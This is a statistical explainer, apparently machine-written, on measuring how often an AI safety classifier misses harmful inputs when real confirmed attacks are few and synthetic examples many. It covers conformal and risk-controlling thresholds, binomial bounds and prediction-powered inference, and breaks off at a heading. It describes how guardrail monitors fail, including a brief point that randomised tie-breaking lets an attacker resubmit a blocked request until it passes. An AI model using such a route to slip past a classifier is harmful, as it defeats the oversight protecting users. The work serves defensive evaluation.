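# Estimating how often a safety classifier misses harmful inputs from many synthetic examples and a few real ones

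## The miss rate and the two kinds of harmful examples used to measure it

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether an input to an AI system breaks a written policy, for instance by asking for help building a weapon. Developers place these classifiers in front of chatbots and similar services to block harmful requests or send them to a human reviewer. A classifier can err by flagging a harmless input (a false alarm) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss).

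False alarms are fairly easy to count because ordinary traffic contains many harmless inputs. Misses are harder to count because a developer needs inputs known to be harmful, and inputs that came from actual attackers and that an expert has confirmed are scarce. Most of the test material is therefore synthetic, written by a language model or by people hired to play the attacker (red-teamers). The classifier may miss these synthetic inputs more or less often than real ones, and nobody knows in advance which. There are several competing statistical answers to the question of how much a developer can learn about the real miss rate from many synthetic examples and a few real ones.

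### Scores, thresholds and populations

Most classifiers give each input x a score s(x), a number that rises with the apparent likelihood of harm, and the developer picks a threshold t. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) note that most popular methods have this form in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, a statistics paper about classifiers for which one kind of error matters more than the other. The system flags x when s(x) ≥ t. Lowering t catches more harmful inputs but also causes more false alarms.

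Adjusting the threshold only works if the scores are spread out enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs a label immediately with one that reasons in writing first, and finds that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores are at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless inputs, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful inputs caught.

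The miss rate is the probability that a harmful input from a stated population scores below the threshold:

m_P(t) = Pr( s(X) < t ), where X is a random draw from P.

Harmless inputs do not enter this formula, so a service where one message in ten is harmful can have the same miss rate as one where one in a million is. But the same classifier at the same threshold has a different miss rate for each population of harmful inputs.

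Let P be the population of real harmful inputs: those that actual users or attackers send to the service, and that expert review would confirm as harmful under the policy. Let Q be the population of synthetic harmful inputs that a particular generator produces, whether the generator is a language model with a certain set of prompts or a certain team of red-teamers. The letters follow Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, who hope that Q is close to P but do not assume it. The gap is the difference between the two miss rates at the same threshold:

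gap(t) = m_P(t) − m_Q(t).

A positive gap means that synthetic tests make the classifier look better than it is. This could happen if real attackers use phrasings that no generator produced. The gap could also be negative, for instance if professional red-teamers are more inventive than the average attacker. The gap depends on t and on the generator, so a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

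### A running example

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold and runs the classifier on two sets of positives, which are inputs that are truly harmful, whether or not the classifier flags them. The classifier misses 2 of 40 verified real positives and 40 of 4,000 synthetic ones. The observed miss rates are 5% and 1%, so the estimated gap is four percentage points. The numbers are invented, but proportions like these make the problem hard. There are a hundred synthetic examples for every real one, and so few real misses that one more or one fewer would change the estimated miss rate on real positives by half.

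### What a bound guarantees

A miss rate of 5% on 40 inputs is an estimate, and another 40 inputs would have given another number. It is tempting to set the threshold so that the observed miss rate just meets the target and to leave it there. Tong and colleagues tested this practice in a simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, and on each one chose the cut-off so that the observed error of the kind they cared about was no more than 5%. The true error was below 5% in only about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better. (Their target was false flags in one class, but the class labels can be swapped, and the result applies equally to misses.)

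So a developer needs some margin, and there are two different things the margin can secure.

Conformal calibration keeps the average miss rate at or below a target α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that covers many kinds of error. For misses, the rule picks the highest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, where n is the number of calibration positives and k is the number that score below the threshold. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen harmful input as a miss. If that input comes from the same population as the calibration positives, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ordering. With the threshold at the (k + 1)th lowest calibration score, the classifier misses the new input only if its score lands in one of the lowest k + 1 places, which has probability (k + 1)/(n + 1). The rule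 assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

With 40 real positives and 2 misses, this comes to 3/41, or 7.3%. But that figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the developer has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this variation. A conformal threshold's true error rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets, with a wider spread for smaller sets. For a threshold chosen to let 2 of 40 through, the mean is 7.3%, but about 22% of calibration sets would give a true miss rate above 10%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the tail determines how often a calibration set gives an error rate well above the mean.

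Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, use a confidence bound to keep the error rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With δ at 5%, a developer who follows the procedure has at most a one in twenty chance of ending up with a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds α. This guarantee is stricter than the conformal one, so the bound is higher. For 2 misses in 40, the exact 95% upper bound is just under 15%, about twice the conformal figure.

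Simeone and Romano (2025) compare the two guarantees in their review, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, and suggest that the high-probability form may be more relevant in practice. That seems right for a safety classifier. The developer calibrates on one set of positives and deploys one threshold, so it helps little if other developers' luckier samples bring the average miss rate down.

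Both guarantees require the calibration positives and the future harmful inputs to come from the same population. Bates and colleagues point out that the training data need not meet this condition. A developer can therefore train a classifier on any number of synthetic positives without weakening either guarantee. Adding synthetic positives to the calibration set, however, can violate the condition.

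### Why pooling fails

The obvious way to use 40 real and 4,000 synthetic positives is to pool them into one sample of 4,040.

| Sample | Positives | Missed | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 4,000 | 40 | 1.00% | 1.30% |
| Pooled | 4,040 | 42 | 1.04% | 1.34% |

The pooled result looks excellent. It gives a miss rate of about 1.0% with a 95% upper bound near 1.3%, although the real sample on its own gives 5%. The real positives have almost no influence, since they make up less than 1% of the pool. On average the pooled estimate equals

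m_Q + [n/(n + N)] × gap,

where n is the number of real positives and N the number of synthetic ones. With n = 40 and N = 4,000, the fraction in brackets is about 0.01. The estimate therefore falls short of the real miss rate by 99% of the gap, whatever the gap happens to be.

More synthetic data does not reduce the gap, because the gap is a difference between two populations and the extra examples come from only one of them. Suppose the developer generates 40,000 synthetic positives and the classifier misses 400. The pooled upper bound drops from 1.3% to about 1.1% because there is less sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of examples. The extra data makes the estimate of m_Q more precise, but m_Q is not the quantity the developer wants to estimate.

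The pooled figure might be correct. If the real miss rate were 1%, a sample of 40 real positives would still contain two or more misses about 6% of the time, so the running example does not establish that the real and synthetic miss rates differ. The pooled estimate can also be about as accurate a single guess as the estimate from the real sample alone. If the real rate is 5% and the synthetic rate 1%, the pooled estimate is off by about four points, while the estimate from 40 real positives has a standard error of about three and a half. However, only the real sample gives a confidence bound that reflects its likely error. Under those same rates, the pooled "95%" bound would almost always lie below the true miss rate.

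In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026) reject pooling real and synthetic data because the synthetic distribution can be anything, which leaves the error rate uncontrolled. Simeone and Romano report a related result for training models, as opposed to calibrating them. They find that mixing real and synthetic data adds an error that grows with the mismatch between the two, and that reweighting the mixture does not remove it.

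### What is scarce

The scarcity of real harmful examples limits how low a miss rate a developer can certify, even before any synthetic data is added. With n calibration positives, the lowest upper bound the conformal rule can guarantee on the miss rate is 1/(n + 1), even if the threshold misses none of them. For 40 real positives, that bound is 2.4%. Hasan (2026) met the same limit in *CRC-Screen*, a workshop paper on screening orders for synthetic DNA. With about 55 hazardous sequences left for calibration, the lowest miss rate the method could certify was 1.77%, and a target of 0.1% would have required at least 999 sequences. Simeone and Romano give a typical range of 10/α to 100/α calibration points for a target miss rate α. For a 1% target, that is 1,000 to 10,000 points, so the synthetic set in the running example is large enough, but the real set is far too small.

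Hasan concludes that the binding constraint is calibration data, not algorithms, and proposes drawing more hazards from UniProt, a public database of proteins. This is possible because the study's hazards are catalogued toxins rather than orders from malicious customers, so they are closer to Q than to P. Even within the catalogue, mismatch between populations raised the certified ceiling. When Hasan held out one family of organisms at a time and calibrated on the rest, the screener missed none of the held-out hazards, but the allowance for the difference between calibration and test scores raised the ceiling to between 24% and 49%. The small size of the calibration set contributed far less than this allowance did.

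Here, the inputs are hard to obtain, because each needs evidence that a real user or attacker sent it and that it violates the policy. Once an input is known to be harmful, the developer can easily determine whether it is a miss by running the classifier and comparing the score with the threshold. In the usual statistical problem of this kind, inputs are plentiful but outcomes are hard to obtain. For example, a hospital may have thousands of scans, of which a specialist has read only a few hundred. Methods built for missing outcomes therefore do not carry over unchanged. Prediction-powered inference, as Simeone and Romano describe it, needs a large sample of inputs from the same distribution as the small one, and 4,000 draws from Q do not supply that.

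A developer can proceed in four main ways. The most cautious is to compute an exact bound from the verified real positives alone. Prediction-powered inference averages predictions over a large sample and corrects the average using a small sample with true outcomes. In guarded borrowing, the synthetic positives may shift the threshold, but only within limits computed from the real positives, so a looser error level holds however bad the synthetic data are. The developer can also rely mainly on the synthetic estimate and state an assumption about how far it could be from the real miss rate.

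## Using only the verified real examples

A developer with 40 verified real positives and 4,000 synthetic ones can bound the miss rate using only the real ones. This bound assumes only that the real positives are independent draws from the harmful inputs the service will receive. If they are, the bound is correct for any classifier and any distribution of scores. It stays correct even if the synthetic inputs are far too easy to catch or the developer has just replaced the generator. Methods that correct synthetic results with real ones need the same assumption, because an unrepresentative real sample would give the wrong correction.

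The developer can still use the synthetic positives to train the classifier, find its weaknesses and pick a provisional threshold, but can base claims about the miss rate only on the real positives.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the developer fixed the threshold before running the classifier on the real positives. Each one is then a miss with the same unknown probability, so the number of misses among n real positives follows a binomial distribution. After observing k misses, the developer wants to know how high the true miss rate could be before a result this good became implausible. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound answers this exactly. At 95% confidence, it is the rate u at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

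Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. The sum falls as u rises, so there is only one solution. The bound comes out too low only if the developer sees so few misses that, at the true rate, a count that small has less than a 5% chance. That happens in at most 5% of samples, whatever the true rate is.

With no misses, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes (1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, u is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of 5% requires 59 real positives without a miss, and a bound of 1% requires 299.

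In the running example, the classifier missed 2 of 40 real examples. If the true miss rate were 10%, two or fewer misses would still occur 22% of the time, so the data do not rule out 10%. That probability drops to 5% at a true miss rate of 14.9%, which is the upper bound. Had the classifier missed none of the 40, the bound would be 7.2%.

Each miss adds a good deal to the sample a developer needs:

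| Misses observed | Real positives needed for a 10% bound | For a 5% bound | For a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 1%, there is a 45% chance that a sample of 59 real positives will contain at least one miss, and the developer will then be unable to claim that the rate is below even 5%.

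### Setting the threshold from the real scores

A developer who has not yet fixed a threshold can use the conformal rule to choose one from the real scores. The developer sorts the n real scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the r-th lowest, where r is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the target miss rate. The average miss rate is then r/(n + 1), which is at most α.

With 40 real positives and a 5% target, α(n + 1) is 2.05, so r is 2. The developer lowers the threshold to the second-lowest real score, and the classifier now catches one of the two inputs it had missed. The guaranteed average miss rate is 2/41, or 4.9%.

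The rule works only if r is at least 1, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. That means 19 real positives for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, even the lowest real score is too high a threshold to meet the guarantee. The threshold must then be below every possible score, so the system flags every input, including harmless ones. Bashari and colleagues describe the same limit for prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should contain the right one. With fewer than 19 calibration points and a 5% error target, the only valid list contains every label. They designed their synthetic-powered method to ease this problem.

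### How far one calibration set can be off

A threshold set with the minimum number of real examples can still miss more harmful inputs than the target allows. Suppose there are 19 real positives, the target is 5%, and the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The true miss rate, meaning the share of all real harmful inputs that score below the threshold, exceeds 5% whenever none of the 19 comes from the lowest-scoring 5% of the population. Each input avoids that group with probability 0.95, so this happens with probability 0.95^19, or about 38%. By the same reasoning, the true miss rate exceeds 10%, twice the target, for about 14% of calibration sets.

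*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the general result. The true miss rate depends only on where the calibration scores rank within the population, so we can treat the scores as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The r-th lowest of n such numbers follows a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution, and so does the true miss rate when no scores are tied. With 19 positives and the threshold at the lowest score, this is Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of exactly 5%.

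With a larger sample, the true miss rate exceeds the target about as often, but usually by less. With 99 real positives and a 5% target, the true miss rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets, slightly more often than with 19. The chance that it is above 10% falls from 14% with 19 real positives to 2.5% with 99. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues report a similar pattern for 100 calibration points and a 10% error target, where about 46% of conformal predictors have an error rate above 10% and about 10% have one above 14%. For that target, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keep the true error rate between 8% and 12%, but few developers will have that many verified attacks.

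The same spread appears with language-model classifiers. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated email filters to limit false alarms, which is the same problem as limiting misses but with the classes swapped. For a filter built on BERT, a small language model, the paper targeted a false-alarm rate of 1% and drew calibration sets of different sizes. With 100 legitimate emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some sets exceeded the target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points.

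### Limiting the chance of a bad threshold

Risk-controlling calibration, the high-probability approach of Bates and colleagues, limits how often the true miss rate exceeds the target. The developer computes an upper confidence bound at each candidate threshold, then chooses the highest threshold where the bound is below α at that threshold and all lower ones. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) lists Clopper-Pearson among the bounds that can be used.

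For the miss rate, the calculation again comes down to choosing a rank. The Clopper-Pearson bound for k misses equals the 95th percentile of the beta distribution for a threshold at the (k + 1)th lowest score. The developer can therefore look for the largest r at which Beta(r, n + 1 − r) exceeds α with a probability of at most 5%. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) sets out this search as an algorithm, which returns "Infeasible" if no rank qualifies. For the 40 real positives, the two kinds of calibration give very different thresholds:

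| Target miss rate | Conformal rule | Risk-controlling rule (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | flag everything | flag everything |
| 5% | 2nd-lowest score | flag everything |
| 10% | 4th-lowest score | lowest score |
| 15% | 6th-lowest score | 3rd-lowest score |

At a 10% target, the conformal threshold misses three of the 40 calibration positives, and the true miss rate exceeds 10% for about 42% of calibration sets. The risk-controlling threshold misses none, and the true miss rate exceeds 10% for about 1.5% of calibration sets. This is well below the permitted 5% because the threshold's rank must be a whole number, and the next rank up would give 8%.

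The average guarantee holds if the calibration positives and the future input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. For the high-probability guarantee, Angelopoulos and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the draws are independent. Ten rewordings of one attack by the same person are not ten independent draws, so a developer with 40 examples may have less information than 40 independent draws would provide.

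Even when a bound on the long-run miss rate is correct, the miss rate in a small batch of inputs can exceed it. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that an error rate measured on a finite test set varies more than the beta distribution alone implies, because the test inputs are also a random sample. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the lowest of 59 real scores, which supports a 5% bound, and ten more harmful inputs arrive. The classifier misses at least one of them if the lowest of all 69 scores belongs to a new input. The probability of this is 10/69, or 14%, so one miss in the first ten would be weak evidence that the calibration had failed.

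Searching for the best threshold on a single classifier does not weaken the guarantee, because, as Bates and colleagues explain, the error changes in only one direction as the threshold moves. Choosing among ten different classifiers, or ten prompts for the same language model, does weaken it, since one of them may do well on the 40 real positives by luck. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), a paper on language models that control equipment, corrects for this with a test based on the binomial sum. For each candidate configuration, it computes the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were at the target, and it accepts the configuration only if that probability is below a cutoff that accounts for the number of candidates. The simplest cutoff, the Bonferroni correction, is 5% divided by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the bound for a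 classifier that misses none of the 40 real positives rises from 7.2% to 12.4%.

### False alarms and harm categories

A low threshold causes more false alarms, and with a small sample the threshold is usually lower than necessary. When it sits at the lowest of 59 real scores, the true miss rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, about a third of the 5% the developer can certify. Einbinder and colleagues say that small calibration sets in general give needlessly conservative and highly variable results. The threshold may also depend on one odd input. If an expert wrongly confirms a harmless message as harmful and it gets the lowest score, the service will flag every message that scores at least as high.

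How many false alarms this adds depends on how many distinct scores the classifier produces. In the experiments by Bista and colleagues, the guarantee limited false alarms instead, so a stricter threshold meant missing more phishing and spam. The BERT filter produced 1,176 distinct scores and lost almost no recall. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o produced only ten. With a false-alarm target of 1%, its conformal threshold had to move to a score where the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, and recall was 56.4%, compared with 88.7% under an ordinary tuned threshold. A safety classifier with equally coarse scores could have to move from a threshold that misses too many harmful inputs to one that raises far more false alarms. Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 80%, but about 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw. That would be a poor choice for a safety classifier if each submission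 got a new draw, because an attacker could resubmit a blocked request until it passed.

The other large drawback is that an overall bound doesn't show how often the classifier misses any one kind of harm. If a tenth of harmful inputs concern biological weapons and the classifier misses all of those but catches everything else, its overall miss rate is 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that separate thresholds for each group restore the guarantee within each group, but every group then needs its own calibration data. Suppose the 40 real positives divide evenly among four categories. Even if the classifier misses none of the ten in a category, the upper bound on its miss rate there is 26%, or 35% if the developer wants all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence. A category with no verified real positives gets no bound, and the rule flags everything in it.

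### What a wide interval means

The most natural objection is that a bound of 14.9% is too loose to be useful when the classifier missed only 1% of 4,000 synthetic inputs. Defenders of the real-only approach can reply that the interval is wide because 40 inputs contain little information about an uncommon event. The pooled bound of 1.3% is tighter only because pooling treats the gap as zero, and the developer's only evidence for that is the same 40 inputs. Defenders can therefore argue that a narrower interval would understate the developer's uncertainty.

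The reply is right about sampling error. But the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the sample is unrepresentative, which can be the larger problem. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies used for calibration. If those replies had been independent draws from later traffic, that result would have supported a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the false-alarm rate. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail wrongly flagged 15 of 192 replies from one language model (8%) and 69 of 192 from another (36%). This example concerns false alarms, but a bound on the miss rate depends on the same assumption, and the developer could not have detected the problem from the calibration data.

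With 40 real positives, a 5% target and 95% confidence, the only threshold available to the developer is one that flags everything, and few services could run that way. With 19 more verified real positives, for a total of 59, the developer could set the threshold at the lowest score among them and certify a miss rate of at most 5%. The number of false alarms would depend on how low that score was.

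## Correcting the synthetic estimate with prediction-powered inference

The bounds from 40 real positives are wide, and they do not use the results on 4,000 synthetic positives. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can combine two samples into an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average over repeated samples, but only if both samples come from the same population of inputs. Synthetic positives written independently of the real ones do not meet that condition. Two study designs do meet it, and both need a large sample of real inputs.

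### How the estimator works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a researcher who wants the average of an outcome Y that is expensive to observe. The researcher has n inputs with known outcomes, a much larger number N of inputs without them, and a model f that predicts the outcome for any input. The average prediction over the large sample is precise but may be wrong, because the model may err more in one direction than the other. The small sample shows by how much. The PPI estimate is

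(1/N) Σ f(X̃_j) + (1/n) Σ [Y_i − f(X_i)],

where the X̃_j are the inputs in the large sample and the X_i those in the small one. The second term is the rectifier, the average difference between the true outcome and the prediction.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, and a model predicts a tumour in 12% of them. A specialist reads 300 other scans from the same patients' records and finds tumours in 10% of them, while the model predicts tumours in 13%. The rectifier is minus three percentage points, so the PPI estimate is 9%.

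If both samples come from the same population, the average prediction has the same expected value in each. The formula adds one average and subtracts the other, so the model's errors cancel on average and leave the expected value of Y, however bad the model is. Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues note this and extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any kind of machine-learning model.

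Better predictions make the estimate more precise. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √( σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N ),

where σ² stands for a variance estimated from the data. Because N is large, the width depends mostly on how much the prediction errors vary. If the model wrongly reports 12 tumours among the 300 scans and overlooks 3, the interval is 9% plus or minus 2.6 points. The specialist's 300 readings alone would give 10% plus or minus 3.4 points.

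Poor predictions can make the interval wider than the one from the small sample alone. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the predictions a weight λ. For an average, the estimate becomes

Ȳ + λ × (average prediction in the large sample − average prediction in the small sample),

where Ȳ is the average true outcome in the small sample. With λ = 0 the predictions have no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is the original PPI. The variance is lowest at

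λ = Cov(Y, f) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(f) ],

so λ shrinks toward zero as the predictions become less informative. The software package ppi_py estimates λ from the data by default. For the hospital, λ is about 0.66 and the estimate is 9.3%. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain the bracketed difference as a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that a statistician adds to an estimate to cancel some of its random error. The whole method depends on that average being zero.

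### Wrong predictions and wrong populations

If the large sample comes from a different population Q, the two average predictions no longer cancel. The expected value of the estimate is then

true average under P + λ × (average prediction under Q − average prediction under P).

The last term is a bias that stays the same however many examples the developer adds to either sample. The rectifier measures the model's errors on inputs from P, so it corrects wrong predictions but cannot remove a bias that comes from sampling the wrong population.

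This is easy to overlook because "synthetic data" can mean two different things. When Simeone and Romano present PPI as a way to use synthetic data, they mean synthetic labels that a model attaches to real inputs. A safety developer usually has synthetic inputs with known outcomes instead.

In the running example, the classifier misses 5% of the 40 real positives and 1% of the 4,000 synthetic ones. Let Y be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The best possible prediction of Y is Y itself, which the developer gets by running the classifier. Every prediction on the 40 real positives is then correct, so the rectifier is zero and the PPI estimate stays at the synthetic miss rate of 1%, despite the 5% miss rate on real positives.

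The weight λ gives no protection here because it falls when predictions are poor, and these predictions are perfect. Because f equals Y and the method assumes the same variance in both samples, the formula gives λ = 1/(1 + n/N), or 0.99. The estimate is 5% + 0.99 × (1% − 5%) = 1.04%, which is exactly the pooled estimate.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) gives a more general reason to worry about the population. Following earlier work by Xu and colleagues, it points out that a large sample without outcomes helps only when the quantity being estimated depends on how the inputs are distributed. Those are also the cases in which a shift in the inputs changes the answer. The miss rate on known positives is an extreme case, because a developer who has a harmful text can run the classifier on it and see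 whether it is missed, so the only uncertainty is about which harmful texts real attackers send.

### Why adding the measured gap changes nothing

A developer might try to repair the synthetic estimate directly, by adding the measured gap of four percentage points to it:

1% + (5% − 1%) = 5%.

The synthetic rate appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves the real-only average, with the same uncertainty as before. The result would still be 5% if the classifier had missed 30% of the synthetic positives, or none of them.

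The terms no longer cancel exactly if the developer splits the synthetic positives in half, using 2,000 to estimate the synthetic miss rate and the other 2,000 to measure the gap. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is now the sum of the variances of the real-only average and the two synthetic averages. If the true rates are 5% and 1%, the standard error rises from 3.45 to 3.46 percentage points. This increase is negligible, but splitting the synthetic positives has no benefit.

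Without an assumption that links P and Q, no unbiased estimate that uses synthetic data can have lower variance than the miss rate observed on the real positives. Suppose an estimate uses both samples and is unbiased for the real miss rate whatever the two populations are. Averaging it over all the synthetic samples the generator could have produced, with the real data held fixed, gives an estimate that depends only on the real data. This new estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is no higher because the averaging removes the variation from the synthetic draw. For n independent real positives, the observed miss rate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on the real data. The original estimate therefore has at least that much variance.

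Given this result, the developer can improve the estimate only by accepting some bias. Moving the estimate toward the synthetic rate can bring it closer to the truth on average if the gap between the synthetic and real rates is small. But the developer must then decide how far to move it, which requires an assumption about the size of the gap.

In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of a different estimator. They warn that treating texts from a generative model as extra real samples gives no statistical guarantee unless the model matches the real distribution perfectly. With their estimator, synthetic data improve the estimates only when the synthetic results are correlated with the real ones. When the two are independent, the variance in large samples is the same as with the real labelled data alone.

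### Labelling a random part of real traffic

Song and colleagues say the same-population condition is largely untestable from the data, and advise researchers to justify it by how they collected the samples. The most direct way to meet it is to draw the small sample at random from the large one. A developer can do this with real traffic by having a second model, the grader, predict whether each logged input is harmful under the policy, and having experts label a random subset. The outcome that needs expert labels is now whether the input is harmful, since the developer already knows whether the classifier flagged it.

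The miss rate is then a ratio of two averages over all traffic. Let H be 1 if an expert would confirm the input as harmful and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if its score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Then

miss rate = E[M × H] / E[H].

The miss rate is the share of inputs that are both harmful and unflagged, divided by the share that are harmful. Zou and colleagues developed a version of PPI for ratios like this, because earlier versions covered only quantities that minimise an average loss or solve an estimating equation. They work with the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. One of their examples is a social media company that receives billions of comments a day and can hand-label only a few.

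Their estimator needs three versions of the ratio. The developer computes one from the expert labels, another from the grader's predictions on the same labelled inputs, and a third from the grader's predictions on all the traffic. The estimate is

expert ratio + ω × (grader ratio on all traffic − grader ratio on the labelled part),

where ω has the same role as λ. Suppose experts label 4,000 inputs out of 400,000 and confirm 40 as harmful, of which the classifier missed 2. The expert ratio is 5%. On the same 4,000 inputs the grader calls 50 harmful, 4 of them unflagged, for a ratio of 8%. On all 400,000 it calls 5,000 harmful, 300 of them unflagged, or 6%. The labelled part therefore seems to contain somewhat more misses than the traffic as a whole. With ω at 0.5, the estimate falls from 5% to 4%.

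As the samples grow, this estimate converges to the true rate even if the grader is poor, and its variance is never higher than that of the expert ratio. Zou and colleagues also show that it is the most efficient estimate possible only if the grader's prediction equals the true probability of harm for every input, which they call highly unrealistic. More complex methods from the missing-data literature can do better in theory, but they need a good model of how each input contributes to the estimate, which is hard to fit with few labels.

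Labelling inputs at random is inefficient because harmless inputs add almost no information about the miss rate. The variance of the expert ratio is m(1 − m)/(np), where m is the miss rate, n the number of labelled inputs and p the share that are harmful. Here np is the expected number of confirmed positives, so the 4,000 labels in the example carry about as much information as 40 real positives. If only one input in 10,000 were harmful, the experts would have to read 400,000 to find as many. When harm is that rare, even a small false positive rate would make the grader's false positives far outnumber the harmful inputs it correctly flags.

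The developer must also build the grader without the labelled inputs used to correct it. Using the same examples for both, which Song and colleagues call double-dipping, makes the prediction errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. Adjusting the prompt until the grader agrees with the experts on the 40 confirmed attacks would have the same effect. A developer who has no other labels can divide the labelled inputs into groups and predict each group's labels with a model fitted on the other groups.

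Zou and colleagues show that the predictions can come from the model under evaluation. Here, the safety classifier's score, if it lies between zero and one, would serve as the predicted probability of harm. This still reduces the variance in large samples, provided the two versions of the ratio are correlated. It would probably help least with the worst misses, because a harmful input with a score near zero adds almost nothing to the predicted ratio. The developer would also have to use the score rather than the decision to flag. If "flagged" counted as "predicted harmful", every input predicted harmful would be flagged, and the correction would always be zero.

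### Labelling suspicious inputs more often

Experts will find more harmful inputs if they concentrate on suspicious ones. Zou and colleagues' method allows this when the developer knows each input's chance π(X) of receiving a label. Each labelled input gets a weight of 1/π(X), so an input with a one in ten chance of being labelled counts as ten. The expert ratio becomes the total weight of harmful unflagged inputs divided by the total weight of harmful inputs. The developer also applies these weights to the grader's predictions on the labelled inputs before comparing them with the grader's predictions on all traffic.

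The weights are valid only if every input has some chance of being selected for review. Every miss is an input that the classifier scored below the threshold, so if experts review only flagged inputs, they will never see a miss, and no weighting can recover the miss rate.

A very small chance of selection meets the formal condition but makes the estimate unstable. Suppose experts label one in ten of the inputs that the grader finds suspicious and one in a thousand of the rest. Among the suspicious inputs, they confirm 40 as harmful, of which the classifier missed 2. Each counts as ten, so the weighted miss rate is 20/400, or 5%. If they then find a single missed attack among the rest, it counts as a thousand, and the estimate jumps to 1,020/1,400, or 73%. Both figures are legitimate estimates, since finding even one missed attack at such a low sampling rate suggests that many more are going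 unnoticed. But a developer would want to sample the unsuspicious inputs more heavily before relying on either figure.

Whether an input is labelled must also depend only on its recorded features, not on whether it is harmful. Zou and colleagues extend the method to unknown selection chances, which the developer estimates from those features, but they keep this requirement. Many collections of real attacks violate it. An attack often enters an incident log because somebody noticed the harm, and attacks that nobody noticed are missing. Song and colleagues tested a similar kind of selection on house prices, with predictions from satellite images. When the chance of observing a price depended on the price itself, every method gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the observed prices.

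### Choosing a threshold with predictions

So far the threshold has been fixed. To choose one, Einbinder and colleagues use the same search as risk-controlling calibration, comparing an upper confidence bound on the error rate with the target α at each candidate threshold. However, they compute the bound from a PPI estimate, which is the error rate on the large sample according to the grader's labels, plus the rectifier from the expert-labelled part.

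The method controls an average over all inputs, whereas the miss rate is an average over harmful ones only. A small change of variable can bridge the difference. For each input, let

Z = H × (M − α).

Z is 0 for a harmless input, 1 − α for a harmful input the classifier misses, and −α for one it catches. The average of Z is zero or less exactly when the miss rate is at most α. With 2 misses among 40 harmful inputs and a target of 5%, the total is 2 × 0.95 − 38 × 0.05 = 0, because the miss rate equals the target. The developer can therefore look for thresholds where an upper bound on the average of Z is below zero, using the grader's prediction in place of H on the unlabelled traffic.

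In their image-classification experiment, Einbinder and colleagues also treated predicted labels as true and added them to the real ones. The model that supplied the predicted labels was about 81% accurate. The error rate exceeded its limit because the predicted labels systematically understated the error. With the correction and a suitable bound, the guarantee held.

### A synthetic counterpart for every real text

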